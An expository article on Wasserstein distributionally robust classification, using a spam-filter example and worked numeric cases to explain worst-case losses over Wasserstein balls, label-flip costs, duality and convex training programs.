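# Wasserstein distributionally robust classification

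## Choosing a classifier when the data distribution is unknown

Wasserstein distributionally robust classification trains a classifier, a rule that sorts cases into two groups, from a limited number of labelled examples. The usual training method picks the rule with the smallest average error on the examples. The robust method assumes that the true distribution of cases may differ somewhat from the examples, and picks the rule that performs best under the most harmful difference allowed. It measures this difference by the Wasserstein distance, the work needed to reshape one probability distribution into another, and sets a limit on it. The method belongs to distributionally robust optimisation, a branch of operations research concerned with decisions that must work well even when the underlying probabilities are uncertain.

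*Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2019) sets up the problem with a typical example, a spam filter. Each email is represented by an input vector x with n features, such as the frequencies of certain keywords, and has a label y, which is +1 for spam and −1 for a legitimate message. The training data (x_1, y_1), …, (x_N, y_N) are N past emails that someone has sorted by hand. The theory assumes that these examples are independent draws from an unknown distribution P over pairs of inputs and labels, and that future emails also come from P.

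### The best possible rule

If P were known, the best filter would predict the more probable label at each input x, which is +1 (spam) if P(y = +1 | x) is at least 0.5 and −1 (legitimate) otherwise. This rule is the Bayes-optimal classifier. It minimizes the error at x because answering "spam" is wrong with probability P(y = −1 | x) and answering "legitimate" is wrong with probability P(y = +1 | x). Suppose that 70 out of 100 emails with a given keyword profile are spam. The Bayes-optimal classifier marks all 100 as spam and is wrong about 30 of them, and a filter that sees only the keyword profile cannot do better. The same holds at every input, so no classifier has a lower misclassification probability overall.

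The Bayes-optimal classifier needs the probability of spam at every possible input, but the training data supply one label at each of N inputs. When the features vary continuously, the next email will almost surely have an input that is not among the N, so the data contain no direct estimate of the probability there. In their tutorial *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019) therefore call this classifier "not implementable" when P is unknown. To say anything about unseen inputs, a learner has to add an assumption, most commonly that a simple kind of rule will be good enough.

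### Linear rules, margins and losses

A linear scoring rule is a weight vector w with one weight per feature. An email with feature vector x has score w·x, the sum of its features multiplied by their weights, and the predicted label is the sign of the score. With two features and w = (2, −1), an email with x = (1, 0.5) has score 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, which is positive, so the filter predicts spam.

The product y(w·x) is the margin, which is positive when the prediction agrees with the label and negative when it does not. The email above has margin 1.5 if it is spam and −1.5 if it is legitimate. We measure prediction error by a loss L, a non-increasing function of the margin.

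The most direct choice is the zero-one loss, which is 1 when the margin is zero or negative and 0 when it is positive. Its expected value is the misclassification probability. It is also awkward to minimise, because it is flat everywhere except for a single jump, so a small change in w usually changes nothing and gives no hint of which way to go. Learners therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a convex function that stands in for the zero-one loss. Three are standard:

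| Loss | L(z) at margin z | Learning method | z = −1 | z = 0 | z = 1 | z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max{0, 1 − z} | Support vector machine | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Smooth hinge | ½ − z if z ≤ 0; ½(1 − z)² if 0 < z < 1; 0 if z ≥ 1 | Smooth support vector machine | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Logloss | log(1 + exp(−z)) | Logistic regression | 1.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

The hinge loss is zero only when the margin is at least 1, so a correct prediction close to the boundary still has a positive loss. The smooth hinge loss rounds off the hinge's corner, which can help fast optimisation algorithms. The logloss is always positive. It comes from a probability model in which label y has probability 1/(1 + exp(−y(w·x))) at input x, and minimising the average logloss over the data is the same as choosing the w that makes the observed labels most probable.

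A function is convex if the line segment between any two points on its graph lies on or above the graph. The margin is linear in w, so if L is convex, the loss on each example is convex in w, and so is any average of these losses. A convex program minimises a convex function over a convex set. Any local minimum of such a program is also a global minimum, so a descent algorithm cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is not global.

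### Why the training loss is too optimistic

The learner would like to minimise the expected loss under P, R(w) = E_P[L(y(w·x))]. With P unknown, the natural substitute is the average loss on the training data,

T(w) = (1/N) Σ_i L(y_i(w·x_i)).

T is the expected loss under the empirical distribution, which puts probability 1/N on each of the N training examples. Minimising T is called empirical risk minimisation, and most classical learning methods are versions of it.

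For a weight vector fixed in advance, T(w) is an honest estimate: averaged over all the training sets that P might produce, it equals R(w). The minimum of T is a different matter. Take any fixed weight vector v. Whatever the training data, min_w T(w) ≤ T(v), because a minimum is no larger than any particular value. Averaging both sides over training sets gives E[min_w T(w)] ≤ R(v). Since v was arbitrary, the inequality also holds for the best one, and therefore

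E[min_w T(w)] ≤ min_w R(w) ≤ R(ŵ),

where ŵ is the weight vector that training actually returns. The second inequality holds simply because ŵ cannot beat the best weight vector under P. So the loss that the learner reads off after training is, on average, too low, while the loss on new emails is at least as high as the best achievable one. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and Kuhn and colleagues call the gap between the two ends of the chain the post-decision disappointment.

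A toy case shows how far training error can understate true error. Suppose every input is x = 1, the label is a fair coin flip, and the learner chooses whichever of w = 1 and w = −1 has the lower zero-one loss on the training set. Either rule is wrong half the time. With three training examples, all three labels agree with probability 1/4, and then one of the rules has no training errors; otherwise the better rule makes one error in three. The chosen rule's average training error is therefore 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4, half its true error. The gap arises because the learner picks whichever rule happens to fit the sample better.

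Collecting more data shrinks the gap, but data may be expensive or may not exist yet. Other ways of improving the estimate of P are also limited. Kuhn and colleagues point out that, without further knowledge about P, the empirical distribution already approaches it about as fast as any distribution on N points can. The standard remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty on large weights to the training loss. It works well in practice, but Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues object that its usual probabilistic justifications rest on somewhat arbitrary assumptions, such as a Gaussian prior for w. They instead start from the empirical distribution and assume it is wrong by some amount, which requires a way to measure that amount.

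### Distance as the cost of moving earth

Picture a probability distribution as a pile of earth with total mass 1, spread over the space of inputs and labels. To turn one pile into another, someone has to carry earth from place to place. Carrying a unit of mass from (x, y) to (x', y') costs

‖x − x'‖ + κ if the labels differ, and ‖x − x'‖ if they agree.

Here ‖·‖ is a norm, which measures the length of input vectors, and the label-flip cost κ is the cost of changing the label of one unit of mass. (Some papers write the second term as κ|y − y'|/2, which is equivalent for labels ±1.) A transport plan specifies how much mass goes from each origin to each destination. The type-1 Wasserstein distance W(Q, Q') is the lowest total cost of any plan that turns Q into Q'. "Type-1" means that the cost is proportional to distance; other types raise the distance to a higher power.

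Suppose there is one feature and two training examples, (2, +1) and (−1, −1), so the empirical distribution puts mass ½ on each. Let Q put mass ½ on (1, +1), ¼ on (−1, −1) and ¼ on (−1, +1), and set κ = 2. The optimal plan moves the first example's mass one unit to the left, which adds ½ × 1 to the distance, and flips the label on half of the second example's mass, which adds ¼ × 2. The distance is therefore 1. If κ = ∞, labels cannot change. Q puts mass ¾ on the label +1 and the empirical distribution puts only ½ there, so every plan would have to change some labels and the distance is infinite.

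Transport cost is mass times distance, so a small mass can move far. Moving half the mass by one unit and moving one hundredth of it by fifty units both give 0.5. A limit of 0.5 therefore allows either slight changes to many emails or a very strange email that turns up once in a hundred.

The choice of norm determines which changes to an input count as small. The Euclidean norm measures straight-line length, while the maximum norm measures only the largest change in any single feature. Each has a dual norm ‖w‖*, defined as the largest value of w·x over inputs with ‖x‖ ≤ 1. If an input moves a distance δ, the classifier's score changes by at most δ‖w‖*, and some direction of movement achieves that change. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, so for w = (2, −1), ‖w‖* is √5, or about 2.24, and the example email with score 1.5 must move about 0.67 before its score reaches zero. Under the maximum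 norm, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, here 3, so a change of 0.5 in each feature is enough.

The Lipschitz modulus lip(L) is the steepest slope of the loss L as a function of the margin. It equals 1 for all three surrogate losses in the table, although the logloss only approaches that slope as the margin goes to minus infinity. Moving an input by δ without changing its label can therefore raise any of these losses by at most lip(L) · δ‖w‖*. This bound does not cover flipping the label, which reverses the sign of the margin.

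### Training against the worst distribution in a ball

The Wasserstein ball of radius ε contains every distribution within type-1 Wasserstein distance ε of the empirical distribution. Some of these distributions have a few shifted training examples, some have flipped labels, and some spread each example over a continuous region. The radius is the largest estimation error the learner wants to guard against. A learner who knows something about the range of the inputs can also exclude impossible distributions. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues mention pixel intensities, which lie in a known interval, and blood glucose concentrations, which cannot be negative.

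The training problem is then

minimise over w: sup { E_Q[L(y(w·x))] : W(Q, P̂) ≤ ε },

where P̂ is the empirical distribution and "sup" (supremum) is the least upper bound of the expected losses, which no single Q need attain. That quantity is the worst-case loss of w. At ε = 0 the ball contains only P̂, and the problem falls back to empirical risk minimisation.

The formula describes a zero-sum game between two players. The learner first chooses w. An imaginary adversary, often called "nature" in this literature, sees w and changes the data within the budget ε to make the expected loss as large as possible. For the spam filter, the adversary can reword emails, which uses budget according to how far they move in the input space, or change their labels, which uses κ per unit of mass. A large κ expresses trust in the labels. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) interpret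 κ this way in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*.

The adversary need not exist, but it is useful because the worst-case loss bounds the loss under every distribution in the ball. If the ball contains P, then for every w at once, including the one that training selects, R(w) is no larger than the worst-case loss. Empirical risk minimisation, by contrast, gives an estimate of the loss that is too low on average. The bound depends on the ball containing P, so the choice of radius matters a great deal. The bound also concerns the surrogate loss of linear rules, so the robust solution can differ from the Bayes-optimal classifier even when the ball does contain P.

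The robust problem is convex like the original one, because the expected loss is convex in w for each fixed Q and a supremum of convex functions is convex. Convexity alone does not make the problem solvable, since the supremum is over infinitely many distributions, including continuous ones. The main technical question about the method is how to evaluate this supremum.

### Why a Wasserstein ball

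Other families of distributions could replace the Wasserstein ball. An older choice is the set of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, which often keeps the computation manageable. But very different distributions can share the same mean and covariance, so this set does not shrink to a single distribution as the number of examples grows. Even with a million emails, a learner who uses it still guards against implausible distributions.

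A ball does shrink, provided its radius does, and the best-known rival to the Wasserstein ball uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence from information theory. For a distribution Q that puts mass q_i on training example i and none elsewhere, the divergence from the empirical distribution is

KL(Q, P̂) = Σ_i q_i log(N q_i).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of a distribution Q from the empirical distribution is infinite if Q puts any mass outside the training data. A Kullback–Leibler ball around the empirical distribution therefore contains only reweightings of the N training emails. With two examples, changing the weights from ½ and ½ to 0.7 and 0.3 gives a divergence of about 0.08. Moving one hundredth of the mass to an input slightly different from a training input gives an infinite divergence, although the Wasserstein distance is close to zero. Kuhn and colleagues say that models built on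 the Kullback–Leibler ball do not account for "black swans", events that are absent from the sample but could do great harm.

In a Kullback–Leibler ball around the training data, the adversary can only reweight the training examples. Suppose some w gives every example a margin of at least 1, which easily happens when there are more features than emails. Its hinge loss is zero on each example, so its worst-case loss is zero over a ball of any size. No other classifier can then do better on the robust problem, however badly w has overfitted. In a Wasserstein ball, the adversary can move some of the emails towards the decision boundary and across it, which increases the loss.

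The KL divergence is not symmetric, so swapping its arguments gives a different ball. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann's (2024) survey, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, calls the ball defined by KL(P̂, Q) the likelihood ambiguity set, where an ambiguity set is a family of candidate distributions. Distributions in this set must put some mass on every training example but can put the rest anywhere. The set therefore allows unseen inputs but ignores how far away they are, because KL(P̂, Q) depends only on the mass Q puts on each training example. If the inputs are unbounded, the adversary can move a small amount of mass arbitrarily far away without changing the divergence, so the worst-case hinge loss of any non-zero w is infinite.

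Neither the reweighting ball nor the likelihood ball contains the true distribution P when the inputs are continuous. The reweighting ball contains only distributions concentrated on N points. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) show in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* that the likelihood ball contains P with probability 0, whatever its radius. Every distribution in that ball assigns positive probability to each training example, but a distribution with a density assigns probability zero to any single point. By contrast, a Wasserstein ball of suitable radius can contain P with high confidence.

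This last argument against Kullback–Leibler methods is weaker than it looks, because a worst-case loss can be a valid upper bound on the true loss even if P lies outside the set of distributions considered. Kuhn and colleagues report in their survey that likelihood sets centred at the empirical distribution give the least conservative upper confidence bounds on an expected loss in the limit of large samples. The better reason to use the Wasserstein ball in classification is that it takes the geometry of the inputs into account. It allows more probability to move to emails that resemble the training emails than to outlandish ones, which is roughly what a filter facing new messages needs.

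### Where the idea came from

Wasserstein distributionally robust classification combines earlier work on perturbed data and on uncertain probabilities. In the late 1990s El Ghaoui and Lebret showed that fitting a least-squares regression against the worst perturbation of the data amounts to regularising it, and in 2009 Xu, Caramanis and Mannor found a similar equivalence for support vector machines whose training inputs an adversary may shift. The work on uncertain probabilities began with Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 asked how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Pflug and Wozabal introduced Wasserstein balls in 2007 for choosing investment portfolios, but the resulting problems were non-convex and slow to solve, with no guarantee of reaching the true optimum. In 2015 Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, and separately Zhao and Guan, proved that many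 of these problems are equivalent to finite convex programs. That year Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues applied the idea to logistic regression, with the logloss and a finite label-flip cost. In 2019 the same three researchers extended it to the hinge and smooth hinge losses, to regression and to non-linear rules.

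## The worst-case loss of a fixed classifier

Let V(ε) be the worst-case loss of a fixed classifier w over the Wasserstein ball of radius ε. For convex losses, computing V(ε) reduces to optimizing over a single number, which one can do by hand on a small data set.

We can use the following four examples for that. There is one feature, the norm is the absolute value, the loss is the hinge loss, and w = 1, so ‖w‖* = 1 and the margin of an example is y times x.

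| Example | x | Label | Margin | Hinge loss | Hinge loss if the label flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | +1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The average loss is (0 + 0.5 + 0 + 1.5)/4 = 0.5. Examples 2 and 4 have the same input and opposite labels, so every classifier gets at least one of them wrong. The adversary's budget is ε = 0.1.

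### Putting a price on transport

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn observe that any transport plan out of the empirical distribution amounts to N separate distributions Q_1, …, Q_N, where Q_i describes where the mass of example i ends up. The adversary chooses these distributions to maximise the average over i of the expected loss under Q_i. The average over i of the expected distance from example i under Q_i must stay at or below ε, and this is the only constraint that links the examples.

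Now drop the constraint and let the adversary spend as much as it likes, but charge it a price λ ≥ 0 for each unit of transport cost. The problem falls apart into N independent ones. For example i the adversary looks for the destination with the largest surplus,

g_i(λ) = sup over (x, y) of { L(y(w·x)) − λ · [distance from (x_i, y_i) to (x, y)] },

where the distance is ‖x − x_i‖, plus κ if the labels differ.

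These surpluses bound the worst-case loss. Take any distribution in the ball and a plan that reaches it at cost c ≤ ε. Its expected loss equals (expected loss − λc) + λc. The bracket is at most the average of the g_i(λ), and λc is at most λε. Therefore, for every price λ,

V(ε) ≤ λε + (1/N) Σ_i g_i(λ).

Strong duality means that the best of these bounds is exact, so minimising the right-hand side over λ gives V(ε) itself. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn derive this from a known duality theorem for moment problems, but the reason it holds is that V is concave, which means that each further unit of budget raises the worst-case loss by no more than the one before. V is concave because the adversary can mix plans. If one plan uses budget a and another uses budget b, the adversary can apply the first to half of every example's mass and the second to the other half. The mixture uses budget (a + b)/2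 and produces the average of the two losses.

Because V is concave, its graph lies on or below a line of some slope λ that touches it at ε. Then V(ε') − λε' ≤ V(ε) − λε for every other budget ε', so V(ε) − λε is the largest value of V(ε') − λε' over all budgets. This maximum equals the average of the g_i(λ), because an adversary without a budget limit can treat each example separately. Hence V(ε) − λε = (1/N) Σ_i g_i(λ), and the bound holds with equality. The best λ is therefore the slope of V at ε, the rate at which the worst-case loss grows with the budget.

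This argument does not require a convex loss. Kuhn and colleagues give the result under mild technical conditions for Wasserstein distances of every finite type and for balls centred at distributions other than the empirical one. Convexity matters in the next step, which is to compute the surpluses g_i(λ).

### The lowest possible price

Suppose first that inputs can lie anywhere and that the adversary doesn't change the label of example i. Moving the input a distance δ raises the loss by at most lip(L) · δ‖w‖* and incurs a penalty of λδ. If λ is at least lip(L)‖w‖*, the penalty is at least as large as any increase in loss, so the largest surplus is the current loss, L(m_i), where m_i = y_i(w·x_i) is the margin.

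If λ is less than lip(L)‖w‖*, the surplus is infinite. A convex, non-increasing loss is steepest at very negative margins, so once an adversary has pushed the input far enough in the most harmful direction, the loss rises by almost lip(L)‖w‖* per unit of distance. This rate exceeds λ, so the loss minus λ times the distance grows without limit. In the four-point data with λ = 0.9, moving example 4 to the right increases this difference by 0.1 per unit of distance. An infinite surplus makes the bound useless, so λ must be at least lip(L)‖w‖*.

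If the adversary flips the label, the margin changes sign and the same reasoning applies from the new starting point. The surplus is L(−m_i) − κλ. Taking the better of the two options for each example gives the formula of Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues:

V(ε) = min over λ ≥ lip(L)‖w‖* of { λε + (1/N) Σ_i max{ L(m_i), L(−m_i) − κλ } }.

With κ = ∞ the second option vanishes. The expression then increases with λ, so the lowest price is best, and

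V(ε) = T(w) + ε · lip(L)‖w‖*,

which is the average loss plus a multiple of a norm, as in ordinary regularisation. For the four examples this is 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.6.

### Spending the budget on shifts or flips

The formula gives the value of the worst case without showing what the adversary does to reach it. To see that, turn the minimisation back into a maximisation. The larger of two numbers a and b equals the maximum of (1 − α)a + αb over α between 0 and 1, so each "max" in the formula can become a choice of α_i. The whole expression is then linear in λ and linear in the α_i, which allows the minimum and the maximum to change places. After the exchange, λ appears multiplied by

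θ = ε − (κ/N) Σ_i α_i.

If θ were negative, an ever larger λ would drive the value to minus infinity, so the adversary has to keep θ at zero or above. In that case the minimising λ is the lowest allowed one, lip(L)‖w‖*. What remains is the maximisation problem that Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues also obtain:

maximise (1/N) Σ_i [ (1 − α_i) L(m_i) + α_i L(−m_i) ] + θ · lip(L)‖w‖*

subject to θ + (κ/N) Σ_i α_i = ε, with 0 ≤ α_i ≤ 1 and θ ≥ 0.

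Here α_i is the share of example i whose label the adversary flips. Since example i has mass 1/N, flipping that share costs κα_i/N. Whatever budget is left, θ, goes into moving inputs. The constraint divides ε between the two activities, and each has a rate of return:

- Shifting inputs earns lip(L)‖w‖* per unit of budget. There is no limit on how much budget it can absorb.
- Flipping example i earns [L(−m_i) − L(m_i)]/κ per unit of budget. It absorbs at most κ/N, after which the whole example has changed its label.

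The adversary's best policy is to flip examples in order of their flipping rates, starting with the best and flipping each one completely, until the budget runs out or the next rate is no better than the shifting rate. It uses any remaining budget for shifts. It never flips a misclassified example, because that would make the prediction correct.

With κ = 1 in the four-point data, the table gives flipping rates of 3, 1, 2 and −1 for examples 1 to 4, and the shifting rate is 1. The adversary flips example 1 because it has the highest rate. Flipping all of its mass would take a transport budget of 1/4, but only 0.1 is available, so the adversary flips 40% of it. The resulting distribution puts 0.15 on (2, +1) and 0.10 on (2, −1) and leaves the other three examples unchanged. The flipped mass has a loss of 3, which adds 0.10 × 3 = 0.3 to the average and brings the worst-case loss to 0.8.

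The dual formula gives an independent check. Each row below gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss for κ = 1 and ε = 0.1. The middle columns show either the current loss or the loss after a label flip minus κλ, whichever is larger.

| λ | λε | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.95 |
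| 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.90 |

At λ = 3 the upper bound is 0.3 + (0 + 0.5 + 0 + 1.5)/4 = 0.8. The adversary's distribution attains this loss, so the worst-case loss is exactly 0.8. The minimising λ, 3, is also the loss the adversary gains per unit of transport when it reaches the transport limit.

A larger budget would first finish flipping example 1, bringing the worst-case loss to 1.25 at ε = 0.25. It would then flip example 3 at a rate of 2, reaching 1.75 at ε = 0.5, and after that the loss would rise at the shifting rate of 1. Raising the label-flip cost to κ = 2 reduces the best flipping rate to 1.5 and the worst-case loss at ε = 0.1 to 0.65. For κ ≥ 3, no flip raises the loss faster than a shift does, and the worst-case loss at ε = 0.1 is 0.6, the same as if labels could not change. So for a given classifier and data set, a finite label-flip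 cost is enough to make flips irrelevant.

### Which labels are worth flipping

For the logloss the comparison between the two moves has a simple geometric form. The gain from a flip is

L(−m) − L(m) = log(1 + e^m) − log(1 + e^(−m)) = log[(1 + e^m)/(1 + e^(−m))] = m,

because 1 + e^m = e^m(1 + e^(−m)). Flipping example i therefore earns m_i/κ per unit of budget, and shifting earns ‖w‖*, since the logloss has steepest slope 1. Flipping is better exactly when m_i/‖w‖* > κ. For a correctly classified example, m_i/‖w‖* is the distance from its input to the decision boundary, measured in the norm that sets the transport cost. Under the logloss, then, flipping beats shifting exactly when a correctly classified point lies further than κ from the boundary.

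In the four-point data with κ = 1, only example 1, at distance 2, passes this test. Example 3, at distance 1, is a tie. The average logloss at w = 1 is about 0.47. With ε = 0.1, the worst case is about 0.57 if labels cannot change and about 0.67 if κ = 1, because flipping the label of example 1 adds 2 to the average loss per unit of budget.

With the hinge loss, the gain from a flip is 2m for margins m between 0 and 1, and 1 + m for margins above 1. If κ‖w‖* is at most 2, flipping beats shifting for correctly classified points further than κ/2 from the boundary. If κ‖w‖* is larger than 2, the distance threshold is κ − 1/‖w‖*. The scale of w therefore affects which labels are vulnerable, unlike with the logloss, where only the position of the boundary matters.

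Under either loss, the adversary targets the labels that the classifier predicts most confidently. This is reasonable for a worst case, but it is an odd model of labelling mistakes. A person who sorts emails by hand is more likely to mislabel a borderline newsletter than a blatant fraud, yet a single κ applies equally to both mistakes. A learner who worries about ordinary labelling noise therefore gets protection against a harsher kind, which concentrates on clear cases. In principle, κ could depend on the input, but then that dependence would have to be specified.

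### A worst case that nobody can reach

The solution with κ = 1 is an actual distribution with an expected loss of 0.8. When the adversary shifts examples, there may be no distribution that attains the worst-case loss. Kuhn and colleagues give a small example that, translated to classification, has a single training example with margin 2, the hinge loss, ‖w‖* = 1 and fixed labels. The loss on the training example is zero, and the formula gives a worst-case loss of ε.

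Moving mass a distance t towards the boundary produces a loss of max{0, t − 1}. The first unit of distance adds no loss because it only lowers the margin from 2 to 1. The adversary can reduce the effect of this by moving very little mass very far. If it moves a share 1/n of the mass a distance εn, the transport cost is always ε and the expected loss is ε − 1/n once n is large enough. This loss tends to ε as n grows, but no distribution within transport cost ε attains it, because max{0, t − 1} is smaller than t at every positive distance. As n increases, the moved mass shrinks to zero and its location goes to infinity.

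The same construction works in general. An adversary with budget θ for shifts picks any example k, leaves a share 1 − η of it in place and moves the share η a distance θN/η in the most harmful direction. This uses the whole budget for any η, since (η/N) × (θN/η) = θ, and the increase in expected loss approaches θ · lip(L)‖w‖* as η goes to zero. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues describe near-optimal distributions of this kind for classification. Their printed formula moves the mass along the input direction x* that maximises w·x. With a decreasing loss, this would reduce the loss of an example with label +1, so the direction has to be −y_k x*.

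In the four-point data with fixed labels, suppose the adversary uses example 1 in this way:

| Share of example 1 sent away | Distance | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.575 |
| 0.01 | 40 | 0.5975 |
| 0.001 | 400 | 0.59975 |

Here, though, the adversary has an easier way, because example 4 already has a negative margin, where the hinge loss has its full slope. Moving all of it from 0.5 to 0.9 uses a budget of 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.1 and raises its loss from 1.5 to 1.9, which makes the average loss exactly 0.6. This is a counterexample to Kuhn and colleagues' remark that the supremum is never attained for convex losses and unrestricted inputs. For the hinge loss, the adversary can reach the worst case whenever some training example has a margin of 1 or less. For the logloss, it cannot if w is not zero and it has any budget left for shifts, because the slope of the logloss approaches 1 but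 never reaches it.

In older robust methods, an adversary moves each training input as a whole, with an average displacement of at most ε. This adversary is never stronger than the Wasserstein adversary with fixed labels, which may also split an example's probability mass and move the parts separately. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues prove that the two are equally strong if, for every w, some example sits where the loss has its steepest slope. For the hinge loss, this means that no linear rule brings the average training loss to zero. The single example with margin 2 violates the condition. With ε = 0.1, moving the whole example leaves its loss at zero, while splitting it gives a worst-case loss of 0.1.

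Splitting also makes the worst case easier to compute. Without the steepest-slope condition, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues know of no efficient method for computing the worst case over whole-example shifts. The Wasserstein worst case still has its one-line formula, because an adversary that can divide mass in any proportion faces a concave trade-off rather than a hard choice about which examples to shift.

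Kuhn and colleagues report that when a worst-case distribution exists, one can always be found on at most N + 1 points. The flipping solution above has this form, with five points for four examples, because under the ranking rule the adversary flips examples completely until the budget runs out partway through one of them. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues suggest using such distributions to stress-test a classifier by examining how it behaves on the data that would hurt it most.

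### Inputs with limits

Remote outliers are possible only if the input space extends far enough. If the feature in the earlier single example, at x = 2 with label +1, is a keyword frequency, it cannot be negative. The furthest harmful destination is then x = 0, where the hinge loss is 1. Mass sent there travels a distance of 2, so the loss rises by at most ½ per unit of transport instead of 1. For any ε below 2, the adversary sends a mass of ε/2 to x = 0, and the worst-case loss is ε/2. This corresponds to another example in the tutorial of Kuhn and colleagues, and here the adversary attains the worst case. It must still split the example, since moving all of it by ε would give a loss of only max{0, ε − 1}.

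Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove that a worst-case distribution exists if the set of possible inputs is closed and bounded and the loss, like the hinge loss, is the maximum of finitely many concave functions. Because the set is bounded, probability mass cannot escape to infinity, so any sequence of distributions whose expected loss approaches the supremum has a subsequence that converges to a worst-case distribution.

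Limits on the inputs never raise the worst-case loss and often leave it unchanged. Suppose the inputs in the four-point data must stay between −2 and 2 and the labels are fixed. Examples 2, 3 and 4 have margins of at most 1, so moving them toward the edge of the interval raises their loss by one unit per unit of distance. Moving all three to the edge uses a budget of (2.5 + 3 + 1.5)/4 = 1.75, so at ε = 0.1 the worst-case loss is still 0.6. Beyond 1.75, the adversary must move example 1 from 2 to −2, which raises its loss by 3 over a distance of 4, a rate of ¾. At ε = 2.75 every example is at its worst position with a loss of 3, and a larger budget has no effect.

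Limiting the inputs is more realistic but makes the calculation longer. With unlimited inputs, lip(L)‖w‖* describes how much the loss can rise per unit of distance for every example. With limits, this rate depends on where each example starts and how much room it has to move, so the simple formula for V(ε) no longer applies. For the hinge loss, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues replace the formula with a finite convex program. In it, the adversary divides each example into up to four parts, one for each combination of label and linear piece of the loss, and chooses a displacement for each part.

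### An average budget or a limit on every example

The escape to infinity is peculiar to the type-1 distance, whose transport cost is proportional to distance. Under a type-2 distance the transport cost grows with the square of the distance, so the mass that the adversary can move a distance t within its budget shrinks like 1/t², while the hinge loss of that mass grows only like t. Their product, the added expected loss, shrinks like 1/t, so the adversary gains little by moving mass very far. Kuhn and colleagues conclude that for losses like the hinge loss the adversary always attains its worst case when the type is greater than 1.

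The type-∞ distance is at the far end of this scale. Li and Mao (2022), in *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explain that the type-1 distance summarises a transport plan by the average distance moved, while the type-∞ distance uses the largest. A type-1 ball limits only the total movement across all examples, so the adversary can use all of it on a single example. In a type-∞ ball, no mass may move further than ε, so leaving one example in place doesn't allow the adversary to move another further.

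If κ is larger than ε, no label can change under the type-∞ limit. The adversary then does the obvious thing and moves every input by ε in the most harmful direction, which reduces each margin by ε‖w‖*. The worst-case loss is

(1/N) Σ_i L(m_i − ε‖w‖*).

For the four examples and ε = 0.1, the margins fall to 1.9, 0.4, 0.9 and −0.6. The hinge losses become 0, 0.6, 0.1 and 1.6, which average 0.575. The type-1 adversary with fixed labels reaches 0.6. The difference of 0.025 comes from example 1, where the perturbation adds no loss because the margin stays above 1. The type-1 adversary uses that quarter of the budget on another example.

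Adversarial training, which aims to make classifiers withstand deliberate tampering, uses the second kind of limit. At each step the learner alters every training input, within a fixed distance, to raise the loss as much as possible, then updates the classifier on the altered inputs. For a linear rule, this amounts to minimising the type-∞ expression above. This limit suits problems where a spammer can reword each message a little but cannot turn it into something else entirely. The type-1 budget is suitable when the concern is that the population of future emails differs from the sample in some unknown way.

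Large margins can also reduce the worst-case hinge loss to zero in one limit but not the other. If every training margin is at least 1 + ε‖w‖*, the worst-case loss against the type-∞ adversary is zero. Against the type-1 adversary with unlimited inputs, the worst-case loss is the average loss plus ε‖w‖*, however far the data lie from the boundary, because the adversary can always move a small fraction of the probability mass far across it.

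Li and Mao see drawbacks in both. The type-1 ball may contain distributions so much more spread out than the data that guarding against them is overly conservative. The type-∞ ball contains only distributions that stay within ε of the training examples, so if the true inputs have an unbounded range, no radius is large enough to include the true distribution. Li and Mao propose distances in between, which summarise the costs of a transport plan by a measure of risk. One such measure is the conditional value-at-risk, the average cost over the highest-cost fraction of the moves. Setting that fraction to 1 gives the type-1 distance, and letting it shrink to zero gives type-∞.

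## When training is a convex program

For a fixed classifier w, the worst-case loss is a minimum over one number, the price λ. Training minimises the same quantity over w, so the two minimisations merge into one over w and λ together. The adversary's choice among infinitely many distributions has disappeared, and a standard solver can do the rest if the merged problem is finite and convex. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues prove that it is in either of two cases:

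- L is convex and piecewise linear, meaning that it is the largest of finitely many straight-line functions, and the possible inputs form a closed convex set, such as a box with its edges included.
- L is convex and has a finite Lipschitz modulus, and the inputs can lie anywhere.

The hinge loss is the larger of 0 and 1 − z, so it qualifies in both cases. The smooth hinge loss and the logloss are curved, so they qualify only when the inputs can lie anywhere. The zero-one loss is not convex and never qualifies.

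### The program for unrestricted inputs

With m_i again standing for the margin of example i, the training problem is

minimise over w, λ and s_1, …, s_N: λε + (1/N) Σ_i s_i

subject to, for every example i,

s_i ≥ L(m_i)

s_i ≥ L(−m_i) − κλ

and, once for the whole problem,

λ ≥ lip(L)‖w‖*.

The variable s_i is the surplus of example i for a given λ. Its two lower bounds correspond to the adversary's two options in the fixed-classifier formula, which are to leave the label alone or to flip it and incur a penalty. Minimisation lowers each s_i until it equals the larger bound, so the inequalities replace the "max" in the formula for the worst-case loss.

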